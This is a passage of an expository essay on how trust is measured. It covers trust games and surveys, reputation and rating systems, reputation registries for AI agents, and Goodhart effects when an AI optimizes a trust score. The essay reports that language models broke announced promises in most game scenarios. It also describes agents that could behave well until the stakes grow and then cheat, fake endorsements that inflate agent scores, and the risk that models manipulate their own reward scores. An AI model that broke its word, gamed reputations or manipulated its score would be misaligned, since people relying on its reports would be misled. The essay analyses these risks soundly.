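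Carlin and colleagues think this is less damaging than it looks, because people in the same country are all judging the same strangers, so differences between their answers mostly reflect personality. How far strangers deserve trust differs mainly between countries, so the two measures should agree there. But that agreement is also modest. Across the averages of 36 countries, the correlation was 0.29, and chance alone would produce one that strong about 8% of the time. Counting each of 167 studies separately made the result statistically significant but lowered the correlation to 0.22. About three quarters of those studies used students, who may resemble students abroad more than their own compatriots. Still, the survey question's correlation with returned wallets was 0.58, so across countries it seems to track strangers' honesty better than it tracks how much people stake on that honesty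 in a laboratory.

The vagueness of "most people" explains part of the mismatch. In one wave of a Spanish survey, researchers told senders which region or political party the receiver belonged to, and asked the trust question about the same group. The correlation between answers and sending was 0.40 on average, compared with 0.05 when both referred to people in general. Some of that increase may come from party loyalty, which would affect both measures, but one would also expect an increase if respondents think of different people when they hear "most people."

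### Belief, generosity and risk

Sapienza and colleagues offer the best explanation of the conflicting results. They argue that how much people send depends on both their beliefs about what receivers will do and their own preferences, such as generosity and willingness to take risks, while the survey question mostly measures the beliefs. To separate the two, they had 502 business students in Chicago play both roles and predict how much receivers would return for every possible amount sent. They paid $10 for each accurate prediction.

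In this version, only senders started with money, $50 each. A sender who passes on a quarter of it, $12.50, keeps $37.50 and the receiver gets $37.50, so they end up equal even if the receiver returns nothing. Sapienza and colleagues therefore treat anything up to a quarter as possible charity. Consistent with this, students' predictions correlated with how much they sent only among those who sent more than a quarter. The survey answers also correlated with predictions only for large amounts.

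The students who returned more as receivers also expected more from receivers when they were senders. This would explain the Harvard result, since honest people would assume that others are like them and so give trusting answers.

It also suggests another reason, besides learning from experience, why average trust might follow average trustworthiness. If people assume others are like themselves, a country of honest people will give trusting answers even if nobody has learned how honest others are.

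Kovacs and colleagues measured generosity separately with a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another who has no say. Dictator-game giving accounted for 10.4% of the variation in trust-game sending. Expected returns accounted for 4.5%, willingness to take risks for 0.9%, and more than four fifths remained unexplained. Only about 44% of senders' choices made sense as attempts to earn money. In the rest, senders either sent money although they expected to break even or lose, or kept money although they expected to profit from sending it.

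These results only partly support Sapienza and colleagues' account. Sending clearly measures generosity at least as much as trust, but generosity also predicted the survey answers, which should not happen if the question measured only beliefs. Generous people may assume that others are generous, as the Chicago students seem to have done. Or some people may want to sound kind. Naef and Schupp found that respondents keen to make a good impression gave slightly more trusting answers to their scale.

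The amount returned has the same problem. Generosity in the dictator game was its best predictor too, so a receiver who returns a lot may be repaying the sender's trust or may just like giving money away. Ermisch and colleagues designed their all-or-nothing game partly for this reason. Their receivers knew that the sender had been told about the £22, so paying it meant doing what the sender had relied on them to do. Senders also had to risk all of their money or none of it, which is more like a real loan than the standard game, where many senders hedge by risking only part.

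When people play repeatedly with the same partner, their trust comes to depend on the partner's conduct. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 studies with 8,285 participants and measured how much the amount people sent changed between the first round and the last. How much the partner had returned was by far the strongest influence. Information about the partner's morality also had some effect, but group membership had none in studies that paired people with members of their own or another group. This is good evidence for the learning that the equilibrium argument requires, though under ideal conditions, since senders find out within minutes whether the other player reciprocated.

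### Loans and incomes outside the laboratory

If the amount returned in a trust game measures trustworthiness, it should predict who is trustworthy outside the experiment. The economist Dean Karlan tested this in a 2005 study in which borrowers from a Peruvian microcredit programme played the game. Those who returned more as receivers were less likely to default on their real loans. He found no similar support for the amount sent as a measure of trust. The borrowers knew one another and borrowed in groups, so the result may not apply to dealings between strangers. Even so, this is a more demanding test than correlating two behaviours in the same laboratory.

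A lender could usefully have screened applicants by how much they returned in the game, since that predicted repayment. Screening by how much they sent might mainly have identified people who were generous or liked a gamble.

Trusting too much also seems costly outside the laboratory. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso compared the incomes of Europeans who had placed themselves on a scale of trust in others. Income rose with trust up to a point and then fell. They explain this by the same projection that Sapienza and colleagues found. Very honest people think others are like them, so they take too many risks and get cheated more often. Dishonest people expect dishonesty, so they avoid being cheated but turn down deals that would have paid. The study is correlational, and a low income might itself make people wary. But if the explanation is right,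 a campaign that raised everyone's trust by the same amount would help the suspicious and harm those who already trusted too much, and an average score would not distinguish the two effects.

### Language models as players

Researchers have run the same games with large language models, usually by describing the rules in text and asking for an amount. The wording of the prompt can strongly affect the answer. The prompts in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), for example, open by describing the model as a certain kind of assistant, such as a helpful, profit-maximizing or risk-seeking one.

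Researchers can only infer that generosity drives sending in human players, but in models they can change something inside the player and observe the effect. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used the dictator game to find a "steering vector", a direction in a model's internal activity that makes it give more when researchers push along it and less when they push the other way. When they applied the same vector in the trust game, pushing towards generosity raised the amount the model invested and pushing away lowered it. Nobody had given the model any reason to think better of the receiver. The vector might also have shifted the model's expectations, but the simplest reading is that the "trust" score rose because the model had become more generous.

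Different measures of trust give conflicting results for models, as they do for people. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each talk to another copy of itself. They tried several ways of building trust, such as friendly small talk or an instruction describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games for stakes of up to $100,000, and by checking whether the model changed its answer to a contested question when its partner argued against it. Methods that raised one kind of score often did little for the others or lowered them. Combining small talk with a trusting instruction worked best for persuasion but worst for investment. A developer who checked only the investment games could therefore miss that a model had become much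 easier to persuade.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard sent about as much as human players in a single game but differed from them in what they returned. A model that acts for a user is mostly in the receiver's position, so what it returns matters more than what it sends.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied that half in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. They showed each of 20 models five past transactions, asked it to predict what share the next receiver would return, used the prediction to generate five new transactions, and repeated this 30 times. Because each round passes on only five transactions, the predictions drift towards the model's default assumptions. GPT-4.1's assumptions came closest to human behaviour, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were more pessimistic.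 GPT-4.1's assumptions also predicted its own returns slightly better than human averages did, which resembles the Chicago students' habit of judging others by themselves.

Yan and colleagues then compared the models' assumptions with their scores on other tests. Models whose assumptions were closest to human behaviour tended to give riskier answers on a safety benchmark, with a correlation of 0.58. This is weak evidence against treating human-like play as a sign of good character. It was the only significant result among three benchmarks, and at $p = 0.039$ it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The correlation also uses closeness to human behaviour, which doesn't distinguish models that are more generous than humans from those that are less generous.

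Whether generous play predicts honest conduct in other tasks is still an open question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preferences inferred from a model's choices in one game generally correlated with those inferred from other games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six group games and then work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that made more effort in a game where the group's reward depends on whichever member makes the least effort produced more accurate reports, even after adjustment for general ability. However, none of the six was a trust game, and a team can cooperate well on a report without any of its members having had a reason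 to lie.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, came closer to testing honesty. They told each of nine leading models that it had publicly announced a certain move, told it what the other players had announced, and let it choose its real move in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and their written reasoning mostly showed no sign that they had noticed breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they had chosen, which is plausible but untested, and people often feel more bound by what they have said themselves.

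Their classification also shows why generosity is a poor guide to honesty. It includes "altruistic" lies, in which a player breaks its word at its own expense to benefit the group. A model that announces it will contribute nothing to a common fund and then contributes everything has been generous, but it has also misled everyone who planned around its announcement. Training a model to give more in games could make this behavior more likely. To find out whether generous models are honest, researchers would have to measure both how much the models return in trust games and whether the same models keep their word in unrelated work, such as by truthfully reporting that a task had failed. None of these studies did both.

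### Trust as reduced monitoring

Cooperation between AI agents is easy to count, but the count can mislead as a measure of how far they trust one another, and even as a description of how they behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which covers nine open-weight models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, reports that a group's overall cooperation may not reflect how its individual members act. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, make the more fundamental objection that cooperation is an outcome and trust is only one of its causes. They include the trust game in this criticism, because sending money is itself a cooperative move. They propose to measure trust by how much less an agent checks on its partner once the partner has behaved well.

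Their model is a repeated game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect, and a player must pay a small cost to find out what the other did. A player using the strategy "tit for tat" pays this cost every round, because it cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. A "trust-based" player starts the same way. Once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a set threshold, it keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently.

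Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, the threshold is 5, and a trust-based player then checks one round in ten. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round, and each check deducts 0.2 points.

| Pair of players | Rounds with cooperation | Checks per player | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat players | 100% | 50 | 0.80 |
| Two trust-based players | 100% | about 9.5 | about 0.96 |

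Both pairs cooperate in every round, although the tit-for-tat players keep checking each other's moves. Someone who looked only at the cooperation rate could not tell the pairs apart.

Perret and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied whichever strategies earned the most. When checking was costly, trust-based strategies increased cooperation most in games with a strong temptation to defect. They also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake. A single mistake can end mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, but a player who isn't checking can't retaliate.

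But trust-based players are also easier to cheat. Perret and colleagues included a strategy that cooperates until the threshold and then defects in every round. With the numbers above, a trust-based player would take about ten rounds on average to catch it. Until then, a researcher who measured trust by the drop in checking would correctly record the victim as trusting, since the measure does not assess whether the partner deserves that trust.

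## Club membership, friendship ties and online ratings as signs of trustworthiness

Network indicators are based on the idea that a player who stops checking on a partner is in less danger if someone else would notice the partner cheating and tell others.

### How ties might make people honest

Suppose a builder makes a yearly profit $v$ from each regular customer, expects to work for another $T$ years, and could gain $g$ by cheating one of them. If that customer leaves and persuades $n$ others to leave too, the builder does better by staying honest when

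$$(1+n)\,v\,T > g$$

If $v$ is 50 euros, $T$ is four years and $g$ is 500 euros, a builder who loses only the cheated customer gives up 200 euros and comes out 300 euros ahead. If two more customers hear about it and leave, the builder gives up 600 euros, which is more than the gain from cheating. Repeated dealings (a long $T$) and shared acquaintances (a large $n$) can therefore keep a selfish builder honest, but this incentive weakens as the builder nears retirement and $T$ falls towards zero.

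A lasting disposition to be honest would have to come from somewhere else, and the usual explanation is that people learn norms in associations. Putnam, in *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, defines social capital as the "networks, norms, and trust" that help people act together more effectively. His research on Italian local government had convinced him that governments work better where citizens take part in community life, and in *Bowling Alone* (1995) he extended the argument to the United States. He argued that members of a choir or a parents' association get used to returning favours, hear about one another's reputations, and come to think in terms of "we" as well as "I".

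Putnam also reports that people who join groups tend to trust others more, and he cites evidence from John Brehm and Wendy Rahn that joining mostly leads to trusting rather than the reverse. This worried him because membership of American groups, from the Red Cross to bowling leagues, had fallen by roughly 25% to 50% over two or three decades.

However, evidence that club members are more trusting doesn't show that they are more trustworthy. People might become more trusting because they like the other members of their choir, without anybody becoming more honest. The pattern may also not hold between countries, since Knack and Keefer found no association between group membership and trust when they compared countries. Putnam's definition of social capital includes trust, which makes his claim harder to test. A researcher who combines survey trust and club membership in one index can't then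 use that index to show that clubs produce trust.

### Club life and the Nazi Party

Members of a club can be reliable towards one another and still use their ties to harm other people. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) studied this in Germany between the wars. They used city directories from the 1920s to count 22,127 associations in 229 towns and cities, leaving out political and religious groups. More than 45% were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeders' associations, and another 13.5% were military associations. They then matched the towns to a random sample of Nazi membership cards, which identified 9,169 people who joined between 1925 and January 1933, when the party entered government.

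The Nazi Party recruited faster in towns with more clubs per head. By estimates scaled up from the sample, it gained about 35 members per 1,000 inhabitants in towns with above-median club density and about 28 in the rest, a difference of 27%. Clubs were scarcer in larger towns and in those with more Catholics or industrial workers, and Catholics and workers were also less inclined to join the party, so the researchers adjusted for all three factors. After this adjustment, towns with club density one standard deviation higher had a rate of party entry a quarter of a standard deviation higher. They also gave the Nazis about 0.9 percentage points more of the vote in 1928, when the party's average share in these towns was only 3.4%.

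Chess clubs, hiking clubs and other groups with no military or nationalist character predicted Nazi party entry nearly as well as military clubs did, which suggests that the link does not just reflect nationalist towns having more clubs and more Nazis. Towns whose associations had sent delegates to the democratic congresses of the 1848 revolution also tended to have more clubs in the 1920s, and those delegates had campaigned for universal human rights. The estimated link between clubs and party entry fell by about half when the researchers compared only towns within the same state. They consider that comparison too strict because it removes differences in how states lifted their old restrictions on clubs, which are part of the historical variation the study relies on. Still, other differences between states may explain part of the link.

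Historical evidence suggests that clubs helped the Nazi Party recruit through personal ties. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members. Another recruit recalled that he had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a colleague he respected was one of their local leaders. He may have been right to trust the colleague in ordinary dealings, but he extended that trust to the party. The membership figures fit these accounts. In towns with more clubs, existing members brought in new ones faster, even after Satyanath and colleagues allowed for any permanent differences between towns.

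The link between clubs and party entry depended on a state's political stability. The researchers measured stability by how long the longest-serving government and party had held office, and by how much of the time at least one of the main pro-democratic parties had governed. Outside Prussia, one standard deviation more clubs was associated with 0.44 standard deviations more party entry in the less stable states, and with no increase in the more stable ones. In Prussia, which one democratic coalition ruled from 1919 to 1932, the link was small and not statistically significant.

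Satyanath and colleagues conclude that working institutions can limit the dangers of an active civic life. People in stable states may have had more reason to trust the democratic process. But the Prussian government also banned political uniforms, cracked down on the Nazi paramilitaries and barred Hitler from speaking for long periods, so it may have held the Nazi party back directly, whatever its citizens thought of democracy.

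Clubs predicted entry into the Nazi party whether their ties were "bonding" (among people who are already alike) or "bridging" (between people of different backgrounds). This weakens a possible reply from Putnam, who draws the distinction and expects harm only from bonding ties. A chess club is a bridging club because anyone who likes chess can join, including a party recruiter. An official who ranked German towns by their clubs in 1928 would, on average, have given the highest ranks to the towns where the Nazis were growing fastest.

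### Who is friends with whom

City directories list clubs but not friendships. In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) used data on 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44 and their 21 billion friendships to separate three things that writers on social capital often treat as one: friendships between richer and poorer people, the cohesion of friendship networks, and civic engagement.

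The first measure is economic connectedness. Users were ranked by socioeconomic status, using information such as education and neighbourhood income, and split at the median. A place's economic connectedness is the average share of its poorer residents' friends who come from the richer half, divided by 50%. Nationally, that share is 38.8%, which gives a value of 0.78.

Cohesion is closer to the builder's situation, because it concerns whether people's acquaintances know one another. One measure is clustering, the share of pairs of a person's friends who are friends with each other. If Anna has three friends, they form three pairs, and if only one pair are friends, her clustering is one third. Another measure is the support ratio, the share of friendships in which the two people have at least one friend in common. Mutual friends can see how the two treat each other and react if one behaves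 badly.

Chetty and colleagues then compared each measure with a county's upward mobility, meaning the average adult income rank of people who grew up there with parents at the 25th percentile of income.

| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with economic connectedness | Correlation with upward mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic connectedness | Friendships between poorer and richer people | – | 0.65 |
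| Clustering | Friends of the same person who know each other | 0.01 | Weak |
| Support ratio | Friendships with a mutual friend | −0.25 | Weak |
| Penn State index | Participation in civic organizations and similar activity | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Volunteering rate | Membership of volunteering or activism groups on Facebook | 0.46 | Weak |

Children from low-income families tend to reach much higher incomes in places where poorer people have more friends from the richer half. In Minneapolis, where 49% of poorer people's friends come from that half, these children reach the 43rd percentile of household income on average. In Indianapolis, where the share is 32%, they reach the 34th. These are correlations between places, so they don't prove that new friendships would raise anybody's income.

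Clustering and the support ratio have the strongest theoretical link to trustworthiness, but neither is closely related to mobility. Chetty and colleagues suggest that many close-knit poor communities lack contact with people who could offer information or opportunities. Economic connectedness probably matters because it provides that contact. A friend who passes on news of a job is useful whether or not strangers in the town return lost wallets, so the figure of 0.65 is not evidence that connected places are more honest. The study did not measure honest conduct, so it could not check any of the indicators against it.

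The direction of a relationship can vary from place to place. In Ohio, neighbourhoods with more clustering have more upward mobility in Cleveland and Columbus but less in Akron and Youngstown. Cleveland and Columbus have less clustering overall, so some cohesion may help poor families while a lot of it goes with isolation from richer people.

Chetty and colleagues use Facebook friendships as a proxy for real-world friendships, which is reasonable as long as nobody is trying to raise the numbers. A social network that recommended friends of friends could raise clustering quickly, since every accepted suggestion links two people who already share a friend. The new Facebook friends might never speak, let alone hold each other to their promises.

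### Ratings that decide who gets work

Online ratings record dealings more directly. After a sale or a job, a marketplace asks each customer how it went and shows the results to future customers. In the builder's case, $n$ becomes very large, because a complaint can reach people the cheated customer has never met. This gives sellers a strong reason to behave well, but they and their customers also have a reason to care about the rating itself.

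Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers had become much more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Either buyers had become more satisfied, or they were giving higher ratings for the same service. To tell which, the researchers compared the ratings with other signs of satisfaction, such as the wording of written comments. If comments like "good work, slightly late" came with four stars in one year and four and a half some years later, buyers' standards had probably fallen.

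Their earlier working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, estimates that lower standards accounted for at least 35 to 45% of the rise in ratings in one marketplace, which leaves at most 55 to 65% for greater satisfaction. Some of the improvement was probably real, but a manager who took the whole rise as a sign of better service would have overstated the gain by at least half.

The researchers explain the inflation with a model in which no one has to cheat. Whether a rating counts as bad depends on how future customers interpret it, and leaving a bad one hurts the rater. Suppose the average is 4.2 stars and a fairly satisfied customer would naturally give 4. Since 4 is below average, it could lose the seller work, so the customer gives 4.5 instead. Other customers do the same, and the average rises to, say, 4.6. Now 4.5 looks like a complaint, so the next fairly satisfied customer gives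 5. Eventually most scores are so close to the top of the scale that they no longer separate good sellers from mediocre ones.

In the 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas and colleagues argue that raters feel pressure to give high ratings because they don't want to harm the seller. This is a problem for designers of rating systems, because ratings discipline sellers only if bad ratings can harm them.

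A change in the marketplace's rules gave the researchers a good test. The marketplace had introduced a new feedback system that kept customers' answers private, and customers were candid. When it suddenly made the feedback public, the scores began to inflate. This is an unusually clean example of Goodhart's law, because the measure stayed the same but could now affect somebody's livelihood. It also suggests that keeping some feedback private, where it can't hurt the person it describes, would partly remedy the problem.

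Ratings also miss customers who leave no feedback. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis examined this problem on eBay, which displayed the percentage of each seller's feedback that was positive, called "percent positive". According to an account of their work by the business school Chicago Booth, complaining takes more effort than staying silent, and at least one seller had sued a buyer over negative feedback. Nosko and Tadelis therefore calculated an "effective percent positive", which divides positive feedback by all of a seller's transactions.

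The displayed score and the effective score can rank sellers in opposite orders. Suppose two sellers have 100 sales each. Fifty of the first seller's buyers leave feedback and 49 of them are positive, so the displayed score is 98% and the effective score, which is the share of all sales that received positive feedback, is 49%. Eighty of the second seller's buyers leave feedback and 78 are positive, which gives 97.5% and 78%. A shopper comparing the displayed scores would slightly prefer the first seller, although half of that seller's customers left no feedback. There is no obvious reason why buyers who never leave feedback, however happy they are, should all shop with the same seller.

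Nosko and Tadelis tested their measure in a controlled experiment that gave priority to better sellers, and they report that platforms can benefit from this approach. The measure may have worked partly because sellers could not see it. If eBay had published it, sellers would have had a strong reason to press for positive feedback from buyers who had left none.

They also found that buyers may judge the whole platform by a single transaction, so someone who has had a bad experience may leave eBay altogether. Honest sellers then lose a customer too, and the seller who caused the problem bears only part of the loss. Reputation therefore restrains that seller less than the builder's formula suggests.

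### Reputation scores for AI agents

AI agents that buy and sell services need a way to judge one another, and since 2025 developers have been building reputation systems for this purpose. The scores are meant to reflect the trustworthiness of particular agents rather than societal trust, but the same reasoning about ties applies. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). One registry holds agents' identities and another holds feedback from their customers, who may be people or other agents. In this first draft, an agent that accepted a task would authorize its customer to leave feedback afterwards.

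A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warned that such authorization was only a partial defence against the main risk, which was that people could use fake accounts to inflate an agent's reputation. Its designers expected other companies to build services for judging which reviewers to believe. The version that went live in January 2026 dropped the authorization requirement. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its registered owner and operators.

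Ratings of AI agents registered on Ethereum were highly concentrated from the start. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, which all appeared within about eight hours and belonged to just 394 owner accounts. By the time Liu collected the data, the agents had received 980 pieces of feedback from 197 accounts, and a single account had supplied 65.8% of them. That need not be fraud, since "liveness" was among the most common feedback labels and somebody may have been running automatic checks. But an average over those records mostly reflects one reviewer's opinion.

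Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the feedback about agents recorded on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to May 2026. It is hard to say what the scores measure, because reviewers can enter almost any number and attach any label. The records mix ratings out of 5 and out of 100 with yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Scores on Ethereum cluster at 100, while most on BNB Smart Chain fall between 70 and 80. An average across such records doesn't describe any one quality of an agent.

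There was even less evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked payment histories on Base, the blockchain with the most feedback. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of payment that agents normally receive.

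The researchers then looked for reviewers who might be working together, by tracing which accounts had received their first funds from the same source.

| Blockchain | Feedback records | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
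| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Unrelated people may have got their first coins from the same service, so a shared source of funds does not prove collusion, and the percentages could be too high. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents giving the same few scores with the same labels, which independent customers would be unlikely to do. Large-scale fake endorsement is the most likely explanation for much of this feedback.

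Among agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged feedback raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer therefore could not correct for the problem by marking every score down.

Manipulation is common partly because it is cheap. Xiong and colleagues estimate that moving the median agent's score past a threshold of 90 out of 100 costs less than six cents on any of the three blockchains. The sums at risk are small so far, with median payments of $0.70 per agent on Base. The researchers did not establish whether anyone had lost money. They recommend accepting feedback only from reviewers who can show a real transaction, and limiting how much one person can influence a score through several accounts.

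Even if reviews are honest, some agents can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either protect its reputation or cheat once and start again. The agent does better by staying honest only if the future business it would lose, any penalty and the cost of starting again add up to more than the gain from cheating. In the builder example, an agent that can rebuild its business under a new name in time $d$ loses only about $(1+n)\,v\,d$. If two other customers leave and $d$ is five weeks, the loss that kept the builder honest falls from 600 euros to about 15.

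A good reputation can even make cheating more attractive in this model, because customers entrust more business to an agent with a long and excellent record, and the agent can then take more. An agent might therefore behave perfectly while the sums are small, and a high score would be least reliable when somebody is about to risk the most on it. Gatta and colleagues show that requiring a deposit, which the agent forfeits if it cheats, can restore the incentive to be honest, but honest agents must tie up money too.

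*AgentValve* (2026) handles fake identities differently, in a way closer to how people rely on mutual acquaintances. It limits payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to a part of the network. Creating any number of new accounts there and having them vouch for one another does not increase that amount. The protection depends on honest agents being careful about whom they trust.

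For reputation to keep sellers honest, customers must also leave those who cheat them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put language models in a market where experts sell treatments and customers can't tell which one they need, much like motorists at a garage. The experiments ran for 16 rounds, with and without a reputation system. Among experts with a preference for efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment. In general, repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonesty because customers mostly did not punish it.

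## How much real improvement a higher trust score buys

Fake reviews can raise an AI agent's score without changing the agent. If developers trained an AI system to raise survey-measured trust, gains in the score would rarely be so separate from real changes, because many of the system's actions would affect both how people behave and how they answer the survey. How much good the system does would depend on whether its highest-scoring actions mostly change behavior or survey answers.

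Let $a$ be an action's effect on trustworthiness and $e$ its effect on survey answers alone. The effect on the trust score is then

$$b = a + e$$

Opening a small-claims court might have a large $a$ and a small $e$, while a stream of posts about kind strangers might have the reverse. The system sees only $b$, so it tries many actions and keeps the one with the highest $b$. If $a$ and $e$ follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, the expected real gain from an action that raises the score by $b$ is

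$$E[a \mid b] = b\,\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,b)}{\operatorname{var}(b)}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much $a$ and $b$ rise and fall together, and the variance in the denominator measures how widely $b$ is spread. The fraction is the share of a rise in the score that we should expect to be real.

Suppose the system chooses the best of 1,000 actions. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. All values in the table are in units of the standard deviation of $a$, which is therefore 1.

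| Spread of $e$ | Correlation between $a$ and $e$ | Real share of the rise | Rise in score | Change in trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 4.6 | +2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 10.2 | +1.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −7% | 8.6 | −0.6 |

When both spreads are 1, the variance of $b$ is 2 and half of the rise in the score is real improvement. When answers are three times as easy to move as conduct, the variance of $b$ is 10 and only a tenth of the rise is real. Compared with the first case, the score rises more than twice as far while trustworthiness improves less than half as much.

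The last row describes a system whose most effective ways of raising survey answers tend to make conduct worse, as when a platform hides complaints about cheats. The covariance of $a$ and $e$ is −1.5, so the covariance of $a$ and $b$ is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A developer comparing the three systems by score would prefer this one to the system in the top row, even though this one makes people less trustworthy and the top-row system does the most good.

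The real gain turns negative when the correlation between $a$ and $e$ falls below $-\sigma_a/\sigma_e$, where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$ are their spreads. If $\sigma_a$ is 1 and $\sigma_e$ is 3, the threshold is about −0.33. As a system gets better at moving answers, a weaker negative correlation is enough, and when $\sigma_e$ is 10 the threshold is −0.1. The gain can't turn negative if answers are no easier to move than conduct, because a correlation can't go below −1.

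Searching over more actions makes the gain or loss larger. The best of a million actions lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of a thousand, so the gain of 2.3 becomes 3.4 and the loss of 0.6 becomes 0.9. In a small pilot that tried ten actions, the loss would be only about 0.3, which could easily go unnoticed.

### Why the correlation across countries does not answer the question

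With the spread of $a$ at 1, the real gain is 3.24 times the correlation between $a$ and $b$ across the actions that a particular system can take. That correlation may be completely different from 0.58, the correlation between trust answers and returned wallets across countries, so the gain may not be close to the 1.9 that 0.58 would give.

Suppose a justice ministry and a social media company operate in the same world, where the correlation across countries is 0.58. The ministry chooses among ways of running the courts, each of which changes survey answers exactly as much as it changes conduct. The company chooses among ways of presenting the news, none of which affects conduct. Any gain in the trust score is therefore entirely real if it comes from the ministry and not real at all if it comes from the company. The correlation is the same for both, so it can't be used to predict which result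 to expect.

The correlation between trust and conduct suggests that something affects both, which is a good reason to look for that cause and act on it. But the correlation doesn't show how many of the actions available to a system work through that cause.

Past data also leave out people's reactions to the system. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that putting a powerful optimizer into a society is an intervention that people and institutions adapt to. The harder it exploits a past regularity, the faster they adapt, until the regularity disappears. For example, readers who learned that a platform was choosing stories to make them more trusting might start to disbelieve its good news even when it was true.

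### Four classes of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that they often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the tendency of the highest scores to come with the largest errors. It affects every imperfect measure, and it makes trustworthiness rise less than the score even when $e$ is unrelated to $a$. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 actions that have no effect on anything, each with a fresh survey of 1,000 people, and that half the population gives the trusting answer. Chance alone typically moves each result by about 1.6 percentage points, so the best action will seem to have raised trust by about 5 points. A second survey would reveal that mistake, but it would not reveal whether an action that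 really changed people's answers had also changed anyone's conduct.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats the regressional class as the easiest to overcome, using Bayesian statistics. In the model above, the developer would do this by counting only the real share of any rise in the trust score as expected improvement. This corrects the developer's forecast, but if the same positive share applies to every action, the ranking of actions doesn't change and the developer still picks the same one.

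Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the score into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that trusting customers never check a seller's work and all other customers do. A seller who cheats gains 100 euros if the customer doesn't check and loses 900 euros if the customer does. Cheating is then profitable only if fewer than 10% of customers check, so sellers would start to cheat once trust rose above 90%. Raising trust from 60% to 85% would do no harm, and a researcher whose data stopped at Sweden's 83% would see no sign of danger.

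In the causal class, an intervention changes the path that connects the goal to the measure. People's conduct affects survey answers largely through what others experience and hear about. A platform that filters out reports of fraud interferes with that step, so answers depend less on conduct. Someone who alters the recorded answers bypasses conduct altogether. A more promising approach is to act on a shared cause, such as courts that make people more honest and also make them feel safer with strangers. Even then, Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis implies that the score becomes a poorer guide to what to do next. Once every town has good courts, the remaining differences in trust between towns have other causes.

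*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves people or systems with their own goals. If a social media feed promotes whatever raises trust, a fraudster who runs a fake charity has a reason to write heart-warming stories about strangers, because the feed will spread them and make readers easier to defraud. Rating inflation in online marketplaces is a milder case, since most of the buyers who caused it only wanted to avoid hurting a seller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this class aside because its models were too weak to manipulate their own scores, but it warned that later models might be able to.

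### When optimization stays harmless

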